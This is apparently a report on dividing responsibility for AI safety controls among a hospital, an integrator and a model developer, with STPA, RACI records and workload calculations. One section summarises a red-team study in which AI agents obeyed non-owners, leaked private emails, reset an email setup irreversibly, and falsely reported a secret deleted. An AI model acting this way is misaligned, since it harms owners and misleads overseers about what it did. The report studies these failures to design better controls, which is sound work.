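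The closest example from Google is a teaching scenario from Klein and colleagues. A new version of a service is producing errors, and somebody should restore the old version. Two teams share responsibility for responding to alerts, and each expects the other to act. The analysts find this by asking "Who makes the decision to roll back?" The question would work equally well for the hospital and the integrator, but at Google a single manager could settle it the same day.

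Finding an unowned gap takes more steps than the tests measure. Someone has to notice the risk, identify the control for it, and establish that no party owns that control. Suppose 60% of analysts notice that an untested new model is dangerous, and half of them ask every company whether it repeats the test. Only 30% would discover that nobody does. A method could therefore score well at finding risks but still be poor at finding which ones nobody owns.

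Researchers could test the methods directly by setting up a simulated deployment with a developer, an integrator and a hospital, and removing the owner of ten controls without telling the participants which ones. Some groups would use STPA, others would use a RACI chart or responsibility modelling, and the rest would hold a meeting of the same length without using any of these methods. Each participant would know only what someone in their role would normally know. The researchers would count how many of the ten gaps each group found and how many false alarms it raised, and record whether it identified the missing owner as well as the missing control.

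Because the researchers had created the gaps, their list would be more dependable than one based on expert judgement, at least for those ten. The groups that only held a meeting would show how much of the benefit came from the method rather than from getting the companies to talk to each other.

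## How can several organisations run one analysis and keep it current?

Organisations can combine methods so that each supplies what another lacks. STPA can reveal a missing control but can't make a company take responsibility for it. Once a company accepts, a RACI chart can record that, though the chart won't reveal missing controls. The combination is untested as a whole, and the hardest part is likely to be getting suppliers to take part and accept the duties that the analysis gives them, because they have commercial reasons to refuse.

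### Seven steps from a hazard to an accepted duty

1. The parties agree which losses they want to prevent and which organisations belong in the analysis. Each supplier names its own suppliers, until a new name could no longer affect the hazards.
2. An analyst reads the contracts, manuals and policies, as in STECA, and lists every action that has no named party.
3. A group with at least one person from each organisation runs STPA and lists the controls that the hazards call for.
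4. The group rewrites each control as a duty, with an event that starts it and evidence that would show the result.
5. Each organisation writes down separately who it thinks holds each duty. The group compares the answers and checks whether the proposed holder has the authority, information and means.
6. The group enters the duty in a RACI chart with one accountable party.
7. That party accepts in writing. If it declines, the convener takes the matter to someone who can change the contract, redesign the system or decide not to use it.

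Step 1 needs information that companies don't publish. The map of the AI industry by Cen and colleagues started from 36 large model providers, so its coverage is best near them. A hospital that drew its boundary from public documents might find the developer's cloud provider and miss the small firm that cleans the integrator's data.

In step 2, the hospital can use a method from Carlucci and colleagues, who planned to mark each requirement as evidenced, violated or unknown, and to turn every unknown into a specific request for disclosure. A supplier can answer a specific question such as "Who decides when to retire a model version?" more easily than a general request for safety information.

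*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) reports a small trial of part of this procedure in a Dutch city. The trial examined a rule-based tool that helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Six people from the municipality, the ombudsman's office and civil society groups each spent 40 minutes alone marking up a printed map of the system, then discussed it together. The researchers merged the maps and used them for an STPA.

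The groups noticed different things. Municipal staff added the politicians who commission and approve the tool. Civil society staff added routes for complaints, and asked whether the city's risk assessments still applied to the software version in use. The ombudsman's staff added the least, and one of them described the map as a completely different way of thinking from their own work.

The analysis also raised a problem that the city's public register of algorithms could not have revealed. Because the city kept no error figures for the tool, caseworkers might settle complaints one at a time without anyone asking the developer to correct a recurring fault. The developer took no part in the study, though, and may have tested the tool thoroughly itself.

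### The record for the discharge summary

Suppose the hospital, the integrator and the records-system supplier complete the seven steps. The developer sells on standard terms and only answers written questions. The main rows of their record might look like this.

| Control | Accountable | Who does the work | What starts it | What the work needs | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give notice before the model changes | Integrator | Integrator | The developer announces a retirement date | A dated version of the model; a weekly look at the developer's retirement list | Developer declined, integrator accepted |
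| Compare drafts with charts before a new model goes live | Hospital | Integrator and a hospital pharmacist | The integrator's notice | New drafts, patients' charts, two days of the pharmacist's time | Yes |
| Compare a sample of drafts every month | Hospital | Pharmacist | The calendar | Charts and half a day | Yes |
| Hold each draft until the medication list is up to date | Integrator | Integrator and records-system supplier | A clinician's request for a draft | A signal from the records system | Yes |
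| Check the model version before closing an error report | Integrator | Integrator | A clinician's report | The integrator's log of versions | Yes |
| Stop the tool | Hospital | Clinical safety officer, or the duty manager at night | A failed comparison, or an omission that could injure a patient | A switch that works without the integrator; doctors with time to write summaries | Yes |
| Restart the tool | Hospital | Medical director | A new comparison | The results of that comparison | Yes |
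| Trace and correct faulty summaries | Nobody yet (the group proposed the hospital) | Records staff and pharmacists | Evidence that drafts have omitted changes | A list of signed summaries by model version | No: the records system doesn't store the version |

The developer wouldn't promise to notify anyone, so the integrator bought a dated version of the model. The duty in the last row still has no owner. The hospital hasn't accepted it because it can't trace the faulty summaries without knowing which model version drafted each one. The convener has to ask the records-system supplier to add a field for the model version, and find out what that costs.

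Stopping and restarting have separate rows because the documents that Carlucci and colleagues studied named someone who could expand a model's use but no one who could reduce it. In the hospital, one person can stop the tool on suspicion, but restarting it requires evidence. Stopping the tool also depends on having enough staff to work without it. If the hospital has cut the hours that doctors used to spend writing summaries, the safety officer may hesitate to stop the tool on a Friday afternoon, because that would leave a ward full of patients waiting to go home.

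As a shortcut, a supplier may propose a clause that makes the hospital the owner of the whole system. Blycha and colleagues argue that recording ownership this way does not by itself make a downstream company responsible for layers it cannot control. The clause would also fail the test in step 5, because it gives the hospital a duty without the authority or information to carry it out.

### Why a company may refuse

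*Responsibility For AI* (Norhashim, 2023) summarises what people from industry, government and academia at an AI Singapore roundtable thought each party wants. Developers want to sell their models without much liability for what deployers do with them, and to protect their trade secrets. Deployers want to avoid liability for things they can't control. Both positions are reasonable, but together they leave nobody to repeat the hospital's comparison.

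The roundtable recommended looking for responsibility gaps between developers and deployers. Its summary table assigns that task to both, so each could leave it to the other, though the text leans towards deployers as the focal point. Google's charitable arm funded the roundtable, which collected opinions rather than data.

Hopkins and colleagues explain why a supplier might not want anyone to trace a fault. In their hypothetical case, a company updates its software for transcribing doctors' speech. The new version is better overall but gets a few medical terms wrong when doctors with certain accents say them. The transcripts go into patients' records, where another company's model uses them and underestimates the risk of sepsis. Several hospitals then drop the sepsis model. The transcription company may never learn that its update contributed, and it might have to pay if someone traced the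 fault to that update. A duty to keep records of each update would help create evidence against the company.

The economics of accident law supports this explanation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that when several parties could each reduce a risk, a rule under which one of them bears none of the loss encourages that party to spend too little on prevention. If the developer's terms disclaim all liability, for example, the hospital bears the cost of an injury that a short email from the developer might have prevented.

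The organisations also have to settle who pays for the work. Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 experts for *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* and found that monitoring of AI in healthcare is poorly defined, inconsistent and undervalued. Most of the radiologists in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* thought the vendor and the healthcare provider should share the monitoring, and one objected to letting vendors "mark their own homework". Two thought it would be fair to compensate hospitals for information that helps a private company, perhaps with a discount or paid research time.

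Convening the analysis is unpaid work of the same kind. The hospital is the natural convener because its patients suffer the loss, but Reed and colleagues note that organisations that adapt a model for use are often smaller and less technically capable than its developer. The hospital could include the convener's hours in the budget for buying the tool, while it still has money to allocate.

### Purchasing terms, conveners and auditors

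A buyer has the most influence before it signs a contract. English hospitals can already ask a manufacturer for its safety case, and the NHS advises organisations not to adopt technology that fails the clinical safety standards. A hospital that follows this advice can make a signed record a condition of purchase.

Ready-made contract terms would make negotiating easier. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) describes model clauses for public bodies that buy AI, which a group of procurement specialists drafted with the European Commission's support. The EU's AI Act also encourages the AI Office to write voluntary terms for contracts between suppliers, which the integrator would need with the developer, but the office had not published them as of November 2026.

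Contracts work less well when the buyer has few alternatives. Banks can negotiate special terms, but Norhashim reports that some buyers face a "take it or leave it" offer. Hospitals could improve their bargaining position by buying together.

An organisation with more influence than the hospital could also convene the analysis. A regulator could require every party to attend, although participants at the roundtable worried that regulators may lack experience with AI. An insurer could charge more for cover when a control has no accepted owner. But an insured company may take less care, and insurance works best with good information about the risk, so an insurer would probably be a better convener after several years of claims.

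The records-system supplier is another candidate. Hopkins and colleagues note that such a company connects to all the others and may be able to observe both changes to models and their effects on patients. But its priority is to avoid liability, and if it also sells the AI models, it would be examining its own products.

If a developer won't share its test results with customers, it might show them to an auditor who has promised confidentiality. The auditor could then tell the hospital whether the new model omitted more from clinical summaries than the old one did. The hospital doesn't need to know how the developer trained the model. If the developer has never run such a test, the auditor would report that, which would at least stop the hospital from relying on a result that doesn't exist.

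### When to reopen the analysis

The civil society staff in the Dutch study could not tell whether the risk assessments matched the current software, so every entry in the record needs a date and a version number. The parties also need to agree in advance which events will reopen the record. The scoping review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found that monitoring was more useful when it had an owner and a route to corrective action, so the list below names who is likely to hear of each event first and what to examine again.

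| Event | Example | Who hears first | What to examine again |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | The developer retires the dated version | Integrator | The comparison with charts, and any control that relies on the old results |
| New tool or permission | The software can now send summaries directly to family doctors | Integrator | The control structure, because a summary could leave before a clinician signs it |
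| New data source | Doctors start dictating their notes | Hospital | The flow of notes into the tool, including errors in transcription |
| New user group | Nurses or family doctors start using the tool | Hospital | Who may give it instructions, and who checks the result |
| New supplier or owner | Another company buys the integrator | Integrator | Every duty that the old company accepted |
| Heavier workload | The ward discharges more patients | Clinicians | Whether each duty holder still has enough time |
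| Incident or near miss | A pharmacist catches an omission | Hospital | Why the earlier controls missed it |

Most of these events need only a short review. The convener finds the rows that the event affects, asks their holders whether they can still do the work, and reruns STPA only on the part of the diagram that has changed.

### An approver with no time to check

A duty can lose its owner even if the names in the record stay the same. Owens and colleagues, in *Managing a "responsibility vacuum"*, use that term for monitoring work that nobody is clearly responsible for. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, use it more narrowly for cases where somebody has made a decision but no one had both the authority to approve it and the capacity to understand it. Their main example is software that AI agents write and people approve.

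The organisations compare two rates. *G* is the number of decisions that need approval in a given period, and *H* is the number that a person can properly check in the same period. Suppose a ward doctor has an hour a day for discharge summaries, and comparing one draft with the chart takes 10 minutes. *H* is then 6 drafts a day, and the doctor can check every draft properly if no more than 6 arrive. If faster drafting leads the hospital to give the doctor 20 a day, the doctor has only 3 minutes for each instead of the 10 needed.

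Romanchuk and Bondar argue that checking stops altogether once *G* passes some threshold, rather than only getting gradually worse. If the doctor needs at least 5 minutes to open the chart and find the medication entries, the threshold is 12 drafts a day. At 20 a day, the doctor reads only the draft and signs it. The hospital's records then contain 20 signatures that look the same as those that followed a real check.

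A RACI chart would miss this problem because it would still show the doctor as accountable. Of the four conditions, the doctor has the duty and the authority but has lost the information and the means. The record should therefore state the doctor's role and how many drafts the doctor can check in a day.

It is less certain that the checking would stop suddenly, because the doctor could check 6 drafts properly and sign the other 14 unread. That would still be dangerous, but 6 patients would have a real safeguard, and the hospital could choose the 6 with the most complicated medicines.

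Romanchuk and Bondar also conclude that better tools can't restore responsibility, because even if tools move the threshold, the number of decisions can always grow beyond it. This is persuasive for programming agents, since a company can run more of them at little cost, but a hospital can't discharge more patients than it has. If software showed each medication entry from the chart beside the matching line of the draft and cut the check to 3 minutes, *H* would rise to 20 and the vacuum would disappear. More staff would also work, but 20 full checks take 3 hours and 20 minutes, so the hospital would have to find another 2 hours and 20 minutes of doctors' time a day.

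Software that shows the evidence helps the doctor check, but software that shows only a green tick gives the doctor a reason not to. Romanchuk and Bondar expect extra automatic checks in programming to discourage checking in the same way, by drawing reviewers away from the code itself. That is plausible, but their examples are schematic and they measured neither the threshold nor the effect. A hospital could test its own tool by planting omissions in practice drafts and counting how many the doctors catch with and without it.

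They offer three ways out. An organisation can limit the number of decisions, make someone responsible for a whole batch, or let the system decide and accept the consequences as an organisation. The hospital's monthly comparison is a form of batch ownership, and its weakness is easy to calculate. If a proportion *p* of drafts omit a medication change, the chance that a random sample of *n* drafts contains none of them is

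$$P(\text{no omission in the sample}) = (1-p)^n$$

If 5% of drafts have omissions, a random sample of 20 drafts has about a 36% chance of including none of them. A sample of 60 reduces that chance to about 5%. The pharmacist who accepts responsibility for the batch should know these figures before signing.

### AI agents that obey the wrong person

The record also has to cover people who can give an AI system instructions but have no right to. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents email accounts, file storage and the ability to run commands, and invited twenty researchers to probe them for two weeks. Each agent had an *owner*, who set it up and administered it, and everyone else was a non-owner.

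The agents carried out most requests from non-owners. One non-owner claimed to be in a hurry and got a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the request. The agent then sent the full text of nine unrelated emails. Another agent refused to give out a social security number from an email, but sent the whole email, including the number, when the researcher asked for that instead.

In the most destructive case, a non-owner told an agent a secret and then asked it to delete the email containing the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting a single email, so it proposed resetting the whole email setup and did so after the non-owner confirmed. The owner had to reinstall the setup by hand. The agent reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still on the provider's server.

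Some safeguards worked. An agent refused to alter stored emails despite repeated pressure, and two agents rejected a message from someone posing as their owner. But those two confirmed the owner's identity through the same chat account that the impostor had claimed was stolen, so a real thief could have fooled them.

The study was designed to show that such failures can happen, and it can't show how often they do. The agents ran on early software, and their owners had placed few limits on them. But the division of responsibility would still be unclear in a more careful deployment. Shapira and colleagues ask, without answering, who is at fault for the reset: the non-owner, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the makers of the agent software or the company that trained the model.

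The missing control is easier to identify than the party to blame. Before an irreversible action, the software should get confirmation from the owner through a channel that no one else can use. The makers of the agent software could build this and the owner could switch it on, so the record needs a row for each party. If the hospital's drafting tool became an agent that answered family doctors' emails, its control structure would need to include everyone who could write to it.

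### Letting a language model run STPA

Repeating an analysis after every change takes time, and a language model could do some of the work. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built a tool for this in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*. Ordinary software creates a blank for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe control action, and the model must fill in each blank or explain why the combination doesn't apply. This prevents the model from skipping a combination, but the software won't create blanks for any control action missing from its list.

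Tetteh and colleagues then applied STPA to the tool itself. They found hazards such as a model version that changes between runs, a tampered system description that influences the analysis, and a report released with errors. They used these hazards to write eight rules for running the tool, including keeping a log of every call to the model.

They also tested whether language models would arrive at the same rules by analysing a description of the tool. A strong pair of models covered all eight rules and a weaker pair covered three. The rules were in the models' instructions, so this is weak evidence that the models worked them out themselves. The weaker pair covered six in a run without any rules in the instructions, which is better evidence. Analyses of a car's braking system covered almost none, even with the rules in the instructions.

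The choice of model had a large effect. On three conventional systems, five models listed an average of between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. No safety engineers judged which of these were real or what was missing, so the longest list isn't necessarily the best. Tetteh and colleagues report that one of their earlier findings disappeared when they repeated the experiment under tighter controls.

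A hospital could run such a tool before and after a change and compare the lists. It would need several runs each time, because the same model can give different results. In one test, three runs of the same model averaged 253 unsafe control actions with a standard deviation of about 17, so a dozen extra items after an update could be chance. The tool also depends on hosted models that may change without notice, and the hospital is trying to detect this same problem in its own deployment.

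One of the tool's writing rules requires every safety constraint to name a responsible party. This is risky in a search for unowned controls, because the model could write "the integrator" beside a duty that the integrator has never heard of. The hospital should change the rule so that the name stays blank until a party has accepted the duty in writing.
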